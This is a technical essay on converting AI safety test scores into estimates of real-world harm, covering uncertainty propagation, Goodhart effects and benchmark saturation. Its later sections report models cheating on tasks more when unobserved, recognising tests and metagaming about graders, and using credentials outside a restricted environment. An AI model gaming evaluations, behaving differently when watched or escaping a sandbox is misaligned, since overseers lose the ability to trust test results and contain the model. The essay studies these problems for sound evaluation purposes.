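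| | Success with internet only | Success with models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for the group with models was about five times too high, and chance is unlikely to explain the error. The trial's counts give a 95% interval of about 1% to 13% for that group's success rate, and the median forecast of every group of forecasters in the table falls outside it.

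The forecasters did less badly on uplift measured as a ratio. The median forecast implies that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3 among all forecasters, 2 among superforecasters and 1.3 among virology experts. All three ratios fall within the trial's wide interval. But the same medians imply gains of 8 to 15 percentage points, which are above the trial's interval for the gain, whose upper end is about 7.

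The virology experts forecast success rates least accurately but the ratio most accurately. This is mixed evidence on whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject, and the differences between these small groups could be due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the conversion from trial results to outbreak risk. The outcome was a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters imagined that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of novices succeeded with models, the median risk was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded, against 5% with the internet alone, it was 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it was 1.3%. These answers lie close to a straight line:

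outbreak risk in % = 0.2 + 0.02 × success rate in %

A fivefold uplift therefore only about doubles the risk. The 0.2 is the part that doesn't depend on novices. Including such a part makes sense because laboratory accidents count as human-caused and some people can already do the work without AI.

It is less clear that the forecasters believed this line. Before the trial's results came out, they expected 27% of novices to succeed with 2025 models, yet put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. On the line, a 27% success rate corresponds to a risk of about 0.7%. The hypothetical trial used newer models, and individual forecasters can be consistent even when the medians are not. Still, the same panel seems to have given different risks for about the same success rate.

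Few respondents changed their estimates much after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The first of these surveys is also a rough test of the institute's earlier study. By then, AI had matched the virologists on the written test, a result the earlier experts had associated with a risk of 1.5%. The new panel's median risk estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline. The panels had different members, and some of the new forecasters may not have known about the test result. But an evaluator who had converted that result into a fivefold increase in risk would have disagreed with the new panel.

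The table collects the biological conversions.

| Source of the estimate | Condition | Annual risk before | Annual risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts | AI matches the best virology team on a written test by early 2026 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | 10% more science and engineering graduates can make a complex virus, AI helps with planning, and there are no new safeguards | 0.15% | 1.0% |
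| Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Parry and colleagues, 77 forecasters | 25% of novices succeed with models in a repeated trial, and 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The figures look similar, but Righetti's event excludes accidents and each condition describes a different achievement. The estimates also aren't independent, because Righetti co-authored the institute's study and the institute recommended his five forecasters because of their answers in it.

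### Guesses that show where people disagree

A sceptic can fairly call all these numbers guesses, even if a panel agrees on a baseline of 0.3%. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the scientific evidence at the time did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) observed that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit laboratory skill make it hard to quantify uplift and set credible baselines.

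Waiting won't settle the question either. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten quiet years would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

SaferAI answers that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, while words such as "significant" do not. The evidence supports this. The pilot traced a fourfold difference in uplift to one question about what puzzles reveal, and Righetti's factors show how much depends on whether AI makes people more willing to attack.

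SaferAI also argues that a numerical prediction can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, the modelers have to revise it. This check works for cybercrime, which causes losses every year. For epidemics, evaluators can test only intermediate steps, such as how many novices succeed in a laboratory.

Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for such tests, because experts can converge on a wrong number. The forecasts of outbreak risk moved closer together in the second survey, but by then the participants had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results.

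These are good reasons to publish elicited estimates with their factors and explanations, but they don't justify treating a median as a measured conversion factor. The same panel's answer can change by a factor of two depending on how the question is worded, so the difference between a risk of 0.6% and one of 1.5% is too small to base a decision on. An evaluator can still use the answers to choose what to measure next. It also helps to ask each panel at least one question that a trial or a year of loss data will soon answer, so that readers can judge how far to trust its other answers.

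## How an uncertain conversion widens the result

An evaluator who multiplies a proxy by a conversion factor also has to estimate how far off the result could be. Elicited conversions can be very uncertain. In Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk with AI, for example, the top of the range was 13 times the central value. Uncertainty on this scale usually matters far more than the sampling error in the test.

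In an invented example, a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 test prompts about a risky subject, a proxy rate of 2%. People labelled the answers, so the count needs no correction for a judge's errors. The evaluator wants to know the share of real conversations on this subject in which an answer leads to someone getting hurt. The conversion factor covers both how the failure rate in real use compares with the test and how often a harmful answer hurts someone. Its best estimate is 0.1, with a 95% range of 0.01 to 1. The best estimate of the harm rate is therefore 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%.

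### Adding errors on a logarithmic scale

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(harm rate) = log(factor) + log(proxy rate)

When two independent quantities add, the variance of the sum is the sum of their variances. The errors therefore combine as

(log error of harm rate)² = (log error of factor)² + (log error of proxy rate)²

If the errors are only a few percent, a log error is almost the same as a relative error. The formula then adds the squared relative uncertainties, which is the rule for products in *Combining uncertainty components*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute.

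Climate accounting uses the same rule, because countries estimate emissions by multiplying an activity, such as burning fuel, by an emission factor. According to *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the UN climate panel's guidelines (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), the percentage version is reasonably accurate for uncertainties below about 30%. It doesn't work for a tenfold error, because a tenfold increase adds 900%, and subtracting 900% from a rate would make it negative. On a logarithmic scale, the range runs from the estimate divided by some number to the estimate multiplied by it, so a tenfold uncertainty around 0.1 gives a range of 0.01 to 1.

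The calculation for the chatbot takes three steps, using natural logarithms:

1. The test rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, or 22% of the rate. The 95% log error is 1.96 × 0.22 = 0.43, which means about 1.5-fold each way.
2. The factor's 95% log error is the logarithm of 10, or 2.30.
3. The combined log error is √(0.43² + 2.30²) = 2.34, which means 10.4-fold each way.

The harm rate is therefore 0.2%, with a range of about 0.02% to 2.1%. The table shows the effect of improving either the test or the factor.

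| Evidence | Range of factor, each way | Range of result, each way | 95% range of harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test items | 10-fold | 10.4-fold | 0.02% to 2.1% |
| 100,000 test items | 10-fold | 10.0-fold | 0.02% to 2.0% |
| 1,000 test items and a better factor | 3-fold | 3.3-fold | 0.06% to 0.65% |

Using a hundred times more test items would barely reduce the combined uncertainty, because the errors are squared before they are added, so the largest one dominates. The same thing happens in the climate guidelines' example of methane from dairy-cow manure. Five inputs with uncertainties of 3%, 4%, 20%, 20% and 30% combine to 41.5%. Counting and weighing the cows perfectly would remove the 3% and the 4%, but would only lower the total to 41.2%.

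These ranges assume that each input follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The product is then lognormal too. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, calls such models ubiquitous in risk assessment and notes that they can be solved with a desk calculator. The assumption also has a theoretical basis, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell curve. *Quantifying Errors in Chemical Kinetics* (2026) applies this reasoning to laboratory measurements.

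That argument is weak when a single guess accounts for most of the error, as it does here. The lognormal is then mainly convenient, and an evaluator who prefers another distribution can run a simulation like SaferAI's instead.

### Mean, median and the chance of exceeding a limit

The 0.2% is a median, so the true rate is as likely to be above it as below it. The mean is higher, because the rate could be 2 percentage points too low but can't be more than 0.2 points too high. For a lognormal distribution,

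mean = median × e^(*s*²/2)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here *s* is 2.34 / 1.96 = 1.20, so the mean is about twice the median, or 0.41%. In a million conversations on the subject, the median corresponds to 2,000 that hurt someone and the mean to about 4,100.

Suppose a regulator has set a limit of 1%. The median is a fifth of that limit, but the true rate has about a 9% chance of exceeding it. Those 9% of cases contribute 44% of the mean. If the factor's range were narrowed to threefold and the median stayed the same, the chance of exceeding the limit would be about 0.4%.

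Someone who has to add up expected losses, such as an insurer, needs the mean. US nuclear regulators also compare the mean with their limits. In the regulators' experience, the mean of a typical reactor risk estimate lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles, according to *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). The chatbot's mean of 0.41% is similar, at about the 72nd percentile. The chatbot passes if the regulator requires the mean to be below 1%, but fails if the regulator requires 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The regulator should choose between these rules before seeing the result.

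A drawback of the mean is that it depends heavily on how wide the evaluator makes the range. People often make ranges too narrow. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* compares stated uncertainties with actual errors in areas such as population and energy forecasts, and suggests widening new ranges by a safety factor based on that record. If the evaluator doubled the width of the conversion factor's range on the logarithmic scale, to 100-fold each way, the median would stay at 0.2% but the mean would rise to 3.2%. The chatbot would now fail the comparison with the mean, without any new evidence about it.

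Part of that increase comes from factors near 10, which would mean that 20% of conversations hurt someone. If the evaluator considers this impossible, the distribution should have an upper limit. Without one, the mean depends partly on values the evaluator has ruled out, and it reflects the choice of distribution more than the chatbot's behavior.

It also matters whether a range describes ignorance or real differences between users. *Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models* (Rai and Krewski, 1998) treats the two separately. Suppose the evaluator knows that the factor is 0.01 in 90% of conversations and 0.91 in the other 10%. The average is exactly 0.1, so the variation between conversations adds no uncertainty to the overall harm rate.

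### Steps that err together

Each step in a conversion adds uncertainty to the result. Suppose a conversion has five steps, each uncertain by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, the combined log error is √5 × log 3, so the result is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. This is much less than the factor of 243 (3⁵) from multiplying the five ranges, because errors in different directions partly cancel.

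If one mistake makes all five estimates too high or too low together, the errors don't cancel and the range is 243-fold. If the errors are only partly correlated, with a correlation of ρ between every pair of log errors, the √5 becomes √(5 + 20ρ).

| Correlation between each pair of steps | Range of result, each way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12-fold | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 38-fold | 5.6 |
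| 1 | 243-fold | 51 |

Even a modest correlation raises the mean and widens the range, so an evaluator who assumes independence without checking may underestimate the expected harm.

Using the same data for two steps is a common cause of correlation. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a system that fails only if two similar valves both fail to open. Engineers estimate both failure probabilities from the same records, so if those records are misleading, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. In their example, the average probability that both valves fail is 6.0 in a million. Treating the two estimates as independent gives 2.3 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 2.7, and understates the variance by a factor of about 50. An evaluator could make the same mistake with two safety filters whose failure rates both come from one red-team exercise (a test in which people deliberately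 attack the system).

Steps can also share a cause, such as an attacker's skill. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests including such a cause as a separate variable that the steps depend on. SaferAI's simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which also keeps that expert's errors together in the same draw.

Some evaluators try to be safe by using the upper bound for every step, but this makes the combined estimate far too high. Bogen (1994) calls this "creeping safety" in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*. In the five-step example, each step's true value has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its upper bound. If the steps are independent, the true result has only about a six-in-a-million chance of exceeding the product of all five bounds. A reader who took that product for an ordinary upper bound would think the harm could easily be 243 times the median, when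 the bound with a 2.5% chance of being exceeded is 12 times the median.

The rule can also be used to work out how precise each step must be for the result to be precise enough for a decision. If the result must be within a factor of three either way, five equally uncertain independent steps must each be within a factor of about 1.6. Braband and Schäbe (2015), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition*, reach a similar conclusion for railway and industrial safety, where standards sort failure rates into bands that each span a factor of ten. Braband and Schäbe argue that the inputs need narrower bands, spanning only about a factor of three, and criticise two widely used standards for giving the inputs tenfold bands as well.

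### What cancels when comparing two models

Suppose a second chatbot gives harmful answers to 10 of another 1,000 prompts of the same kind. Its harm rate is 0.1%, with a range of about 0.01% to 1.1%. This range overlaps most of the first chatbot's, so it may seem impossible to tell which is safer. But if the same factor applies to both, it drops out of the ratio:

(factor × 2%) / (factor × 1%) = 2

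The only uncertainty left in the ratio comes from the two tests. With 1,000 prompts each, the 95% range is 0.9 to 4.3, so the chatbots could still be equally harmful. With 10,000 prompts each and the same rates, the range narrows to 1.6 to 2.5, which excludes a ratio of 1. More prompts therefore make the comparison much more precise, even though they hardly improve the estimate of either chatbot's harm rate.

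Climate accounting relies on the same effect. Paciornik and colleagues assume by default that an emission factor has the same error every year, so the error affects the estimated trend in emissions much less than the estimated level. A country can know fairly well that emissions from some source have fallen by a tenth without knowing how large those emissions are.

The conversion factor cancels in the ratio of the two harm rates but not in their difference. That difference is 0.1 × (2% − 1%) = 0.1 percentage points, and even with very large tests it is uncertain by about tenfold in each direction. Someone deciding whether the safer chatbot is worth a higher price needs to know the difference, because it determines how many injuries the extra money would prevent.

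The cancellation also fails if the two chatbots have different conversion factors. Suppose most of the tenfold uncertainty is common to both, but each factor also has its own twofold uncertainty. With 10,000 prompts each, the range for the ratio widens from 1.6–2.5 to 0.7–5.5, and there is about a 9% chance that the chatbot with the better score does more harm. Unlimited prompts would narrow the range only to 0.75–5.3.

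The conversion factor could plausibly differ between models. In the experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a human reader judged about three quarters of the successful attacks on GPT-4o to be actionable, but none of those on Claude, so a single factor for both models would have been badly wrong. A more capable model may also have a higher factor, because its answers are more useful when an attack succeeds.

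A comparison is safest between two versions of one model that have the same users and defences and differ only in a way that shouldn't affect how serious the failures are. For models from different developers, the evaluator should estimate how much the conversion factors could differ and include that in the range for the ratio.

### The shape of the conversion

So far the conversion has been a straight line, so doubling the proxy doubles the harm. The ranges don't account for the possibility that the true relationship has a different shape. Suppose the evaluator estimated the factor of 0.1 from earlier models with test rates between 1% and 4%, and a new model has a test rate of 20%. The table compares the straight line with three invented alternatives.

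| Shape of the conversion | Harm rate at a test rate of 1% | At 2% | At 4% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 2.0% |
| Harm rises faster than the proxy (power of 1.5) | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.57% | 6.3% |
| Harm rises more slowly (power of 0.5) | 0.14% | 0.20% | 0.28% | 0.63% |
| Threshold (factor jumps to 0.5 above a test rate of 10%) | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.40% | 10% |

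Between 1% and 4%, the threshold matches the straight line exactly, and the two curves differ from it by a factor of at most 1.4, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. At 20%, the four predictions span a factor of 16. If the evaluator had narrowed the conversion factor's range to threefold, the straight line would predict about 0.7% to 6.0% for the new model, and all three alternatives would fall outside that range.

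A threshold is a realistic possibility for AI misuse. In SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks. For attacks on large infrastructure, they held that the AI of the time could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could. Murray and colleagues also found that the human experts' distributions for ransomware damage had heavier tails at higher levels of capability, a widening that a range calculated from a fixed factor would not show. The heavier tails are sensible because no one had yet observed a model with those capabilities.

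Curved conversions also make it risky to calculate with averages. Multiplying the means of independent quantities gives the mean of their product, but putting means into most other formulas doesn't give the mean of the result. *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (2014) gives an example from biology with two uncertain quantities, averaging 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing the first average by the total gives the first quantity a 10% share, but its average share is 14.4% when the calculation includes the uncertainty in both.

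Evaluators rarely have enough evidence to assign probabilities to different shapes. Drouin and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with each credible alternative and checking whether the result could cross the limit. At a test rate of 2%, all four shapes in the table give 0.2%, so the choice doesn't matter. At 20%, one gives a rate below the 1% limit and three give rates above it. The evaluator should then report all four results and explain that the decision depends on an assumption the data can't test.

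### Bounds when no distribution is defensible

Sometimes an evaluator can justify the ends of a range but can't say which values in between are more likely. The evaluator may then want to treat every value as equally likely. Paciornik and colleagues describe this as a common way to handle a possible bias in national statistics when cross-checks give only upper and lower limits.

However, "equally likely" can mean different things for a range whose upper end is 100 times its lower end. Suppose the chatbot's factor must lie between 0.01 and 1, and the test rate is exactly 2%. The harm rate then exceeds the 1% limit if the factor is above 0.5. The chance of this is 51% if all values of the factor are equally likely, but 15% if all values of its logarithm are. Both choices are meant to represent ignorance, yet the first makes a breach of the limit more than three times as likely as the second.

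The evaluator can avoid this choice by reporting only bounds. Multiplying the low ends of the two ranges (1.3% × 0.01) gives about 0.01%, and multiplying the high ends (3.1% × 1) gives 3.1%. The evaluator can then state that the harm rate lies between these values, as long as the test rate is within its 95% range. These bounds would support a claim that the harm rate is below 5%, but not a claim that it is below 1% or any statement about how likely that is.

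Bounds become less useful as steps accumulate. Calculating them requires no assumption about how the errors relate, so they are as wide as if the errors were fully correlated. If five steps are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, the bounds are a factor of 243 above and below the central value. But if the decision is the same at both bounds, the evaluator doesn't need a distribution.

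### Choosing what to measure next

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in a result. In the chatbot example, the evaluator gets the factor of 0.1 by assuming that the chatbot fails as often in real use as in the test, give or take threefold, and that 1 in 10 harmful answers hurts someone, give or take 7.6-fold. Together, these two uncertainties make the factor uncertain by tenfold.

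| Input | Best estimate | Range, each way | Share of squared log error | Range of result if the evaluator knew this input exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the test | 2% | 1.5-fold | 3% | 10.0-fold |
| Failure rate in real use, relative to the test | 1 | 3-fold | 22% | 7.9-fold |
| Share of harmful answers that hurt someone | 0.1 | 7.6-fold | 75% | 3.3-fold |

The first input is the easiest to improve, since the evaluator only has to run more prompts. Replaying real conversations would improve the second. But most of the uncertainty comes from the third, and improving that one requires finding out what people do after they read an answer.

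The uncertainty doesn't always come mainly from one input. When Murray and colleagues measured how much each of their four risk factors contributed to the spread in their estimates, no single factor explained it. If four factors contribute equally to a tenfold range, learning one of them exactly still leaves a range of more than sevenfold. In that case, measuring several factors roughly may narrow the range more than measuring one precisely.

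A measurement is also worth making only if it could change the decision. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends choosing the experiments with the greatest value of information. If a developer would release the chatbot at any harm rate below 5%, a study of the factor may not be worthwhile, because there is only about a 0.4% chance that the rate is above that limit. If the limit were 1%, the same study could easily change the decision.

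However, the study may not be reassuring. Narrowing the range to 3.3-fold reduces the chance of exceeding 1% from 9% to 0.4% only if the best estimate stays at 0.2%, and the study might find that the factor is 0.5 or more. Averaged over the study's possible results, the chance of exceeding the limit is still 9%. After a good study, the estimated chance will be closer to 0% or 100%.

Which measurement to make next also depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two versions with the same conversion factor should pay for more test items, but those would barely help a regulator who has to decide whether either version is below 1%.

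## When a calibrated conversion stops holding

An evaluator calibrates a conversion on particular models, users and defences, then applies it to later ones. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies prediction models that stand in for laboratory experiments. It describes trust in such a model as perishable, because retraining the model or giving it different cases voids the evidence for relying on it. Conversions for AI safety tests become unreliable in similar ways when the models, users or defences change. An evaluator can correct for some of these changes, but others make the old conversion useless.

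### Choosing the version with the best score

Goodhart's law is the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth traces it to economics in the 1970s. Noise alone is enough to produce its mildest form, without any cheating or bad intent.

Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best safety score. The versions' true safety has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the score adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.6 units better than a typical version. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for the gain to expect:

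true gain = apparent gain × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Here that is 2.6 × 1/2 = 1.3 units. With 1,000 versions, the winner would look 4.6 units better but be only 2.3 units better. The overestimate grows with the number of versions, but the correction is still to halve the apparent gain.

This problem shows up as a drop in the winner's score on a new set of prompts. But a retest removes only the luck of the first set. If the score also differs from true safety in a way that persists across prompt sets, the evaluator needs outcome data to estimate that difference.

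Knowing how the noise is distributed can make the estimate of the true value much more accurate. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), the true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is always either 10 too high or 10 too low. The formula above would shrink a proxy value of 11.2 to about 0.1. But if the proxy were 10 too low, the true value would be 21.2, which is practically impossible. The proxy must therefore be 10 too high, and the true value is 1.2.

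The correction can fail badly if a few errors are huge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise causes only the mild effect. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the highest-scoring versions can get worse as their scores rise. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that the effect stays mild when the error and the true value are related, as long as extreme values of both are rare.

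A large error in the grader can make a wider search select a slightly worse model. Suppose 1 version in 50 happens to exploit a fault in the grader that adds 10 units to its score. The highest-scoring of 20 versions is then on average 0.9 units better than a typical one. With 200 versions, there is a 98% chance that at least one exploits the fault, and the highest-scoring version is only 0.7 units better. A score far above all the others is therefore a reason to read that version's outputs before trusting the score.

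### Training towards the test

Training can also improve the proxy without reducing the harm. Suppose a developer trains a model on prompts that resemble a public safety test, and the failure rate falls from 4% to 1% on the test but stays at 4% on requests with unfamiliar wording. The old conversion implies that harm has fallen by three quarters, but users get as many harmful answers as before. No shrinkage factor estimated in advance can correct this, because the error depends on how much the developer trained for the test.

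*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows how to tell the two problems apart. Its experiments optimised language models against a learned score and compared the results with a second score, treated as the true value. If independent noise were the only problem, the second score would rise whenever the first did. In some experiments it didn't, so independent noise can't have been the only problem.

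Neth analyses one mechanism, in which the proxy leaves out something that matters. In his example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. Someone who starts with 3 units of each and maximises only happiness ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. Someone who starts with 2 units of each ends up at the same point, but their total rises from 4 to 4.25. Maximising a proxy does the most damage when there is a lot of the unmeasured quantity to lose. For example, training that rewards only refusals can do more damage to a chatbot that already handles conversations about self-harm well than to one that handles them badly.

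The sign that a conversion has stopped holding is a score that improves on the familiar test but not on new prompts written by someone who has never seen the test. This check works only if the developer doesn't use the new prompts for training or for choosing between versions, since the developer would then be optimizing for them too.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the models of interest. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. They point out that a benchmark can saturate below a perfect score, depending on which models are compared and how they are tested.

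A conversion from benchmark scores can't distinguish between models that all reach the maximum score. According to *Section 3* of its system card, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench exercises that Anthropic ran in April 2026. In the pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, experts estimated that a criminal group using a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks would have a 40% to 65% chance of completing one stage of an attack. That conversion now gives the same estimate for Mythos Preview and every stronger model.

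By November 2026, other cyber benchmarks were saturated to different degrees. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, the blogger thezvi describes ExploitBench as essentially saturated but CyScenarioBench as still having room for improvement. The model solved 341 of 869 tasks (39%) on ExploitGym, though some of the rest are unsolvable.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. That is 10% more vulnerabilities found, or 44% fewer missed. When scores are this close to 100%, an evaluator will estimate a much smaller change in harm by converting the share found than by converting the share missed, and only outcome data could show which estimate is more accurate.

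Once a model passes the test, the result can also no longer support an argument that the model is incapable of the harm. OpenAI no longer makes that argument for cyberattacks, and places GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", its highest risk level, for cybersecurity. The evidence is less clear in biology, where OpenAI places the model one level lower. According to thezvi's summary of the outside evaluations in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one group found large improvements over the previous model, another found a mix of gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

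Anthropic's biology assessment now relies partly on exercises with experts. Of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 judged that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so that score still has room to rise. The exercise is also closer to real work than a set of questions, but without a control group, the participants' opinions can't measure uplift.

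Once models saturate the available tests, the decision rests on judgement. In July, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, with no sign of a replacement. He later asked what higher number on the biology tests would have changed the decision. This is the right question to ask any developer, because one who can't answer it before running the test has no conversion from scores to risk.

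### Models that recognise tests

A conversion from test behaviour to real behaviour assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. This assumption is less reliable if the model can distinguish the two, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In the study that replayed real ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as tests or ordinary use. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone would check or grade its work.

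| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as tests | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning states that the model is being tested (alignment tests only) | 1.20% to 26.80% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures. Most of the clues in traditional tests were obvious, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. But the monitors also judged more often in the alignment tests than in the replays that reasoning about being tested had affected what the model did.

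Evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour goes back at least to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour rose in some cases when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

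The newest models show more signs of awareness that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI had already listed awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

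A conversion calibrated on one model can fail on another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%, and by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate without the line was about 1.08 times the rate with it. An evaluator who applied that ratio to Fable 5.2's 7% would have predicted a rate of 7.5% without the line, but the actual rate was 34%.

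The experiment covers a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The unlabelled version was still a test, so 34% isn't a rate for real use. But an evaluator can use the same method to look for the problem with little effort, by running a test with and without an obvious label and comparing the gap in results with the gap for earlier models. If the gap is wider, that is a reason to stop using the old conversion. A narrow gap is weaker evidence that the conversion still holds, since a model may recognise the test without the label.

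Models' awareness that they are being tested also makes improved scores harder to interpret. In Anthropic's tests of whether models would break out of a restricted environment, the share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside it fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Much of that improvement may be real, but the score can't show how much, because the model with the best result is also one of the two most suspicious that they are being tested.

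### New users, tools, defences and attackers

The harm can change even if the model and its score stay the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos, so a score for the underlying model needs a separate conversion for each. Access can also widen after calibration. Business customers can now use Mythos 5.2 through a security product without joining the verification programme.

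A conversion can also stop holding when defences change. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer blocked cybersecurity requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it considers the two models' safeguards equally robust. Someone who used blocked requests as a proxy for attempted misuse would wrongly conclude that attempts had fallen by more than half.

Such changes can also alter a benchmark score directly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to a weaker model, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered. If the strong model solves 80% of tasks, the weak one solves 50%, and a fifth of prompts go to the weak one, the score is 74%. If the filter then flags 60% fewer prompts, the score rises to 77.6% with no change in either model.

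Sometimes the harm per unit of capability falls. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to harden Firefox, and Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. An attacker with the same model would now find less to exploit in Firefox. Attackers also adapt, for example by sharing working jailbreaks, which raises the harm at a given test score.

Williams and colleagues list other things that can change what users ask, including world events, the seasons and new connections to outside services. Changes in privacy settings can also alter which conversations the developer may study, so the data may shift even if users keep asking the same things. All these changes appear as a shift in the mix of requests, users or tools since calibration, which developers can track without measuring harm.

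### Checking a random share of cases

A proxy's failure to predict the outcome is a more direct sign than those described so far, but relying on the proxy makes that failure hard to see. Schultzberg warns that when a company adopts high-scoring changes without an A/B test, its A/B tests on other changes can look the same as before, even if high scores have stopped leading to solved problems. Similarly, when a judge wrongly passes an answer, nobody finds the error unless someone reads the answer.

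The remedy is to check the outcome anyway in a random sample of these cases, because complaints and suspicious cases don't represent the rest. The check also has to use evidence other than the proxy. Ma and Zhao prove that a procedure which treats a model's own predictions as measurements can certify the wrong choice with complete confidence. Asking the same judge to grade its answers again would repeat this mistake.

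Suppose reviewers check 300 random answers that the judge passed and find no harmful ones. By the earlier 3/*n* rule for rare behaviours, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the answers the judge passes are harmful. If the rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful answers only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Each harmful answer the reviewers find raises the bound.

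| Failures in 300 checks | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

A bound of 1% may be enough for minor errors but is far too loose for serious harm, because it allows up to 10,000 failures in a million answers. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 requires checking about 30,000 answers and finding no failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance, which makes better use of the reviewers' time.

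A company has far fewer decisions to audit than answers. In Schultzberg's support example, the company adopts 14% of changes on the test score alone, which is 28 a year if there are 200 changes. Even if it ran A/B tests on all 28 and none had made things worse, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 10%, the risk it had agreed to accept. Auditing a tenth of them would give only about three results a year. Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate as an open problem, but a company with few changes should probably audit most of them, at least at first.

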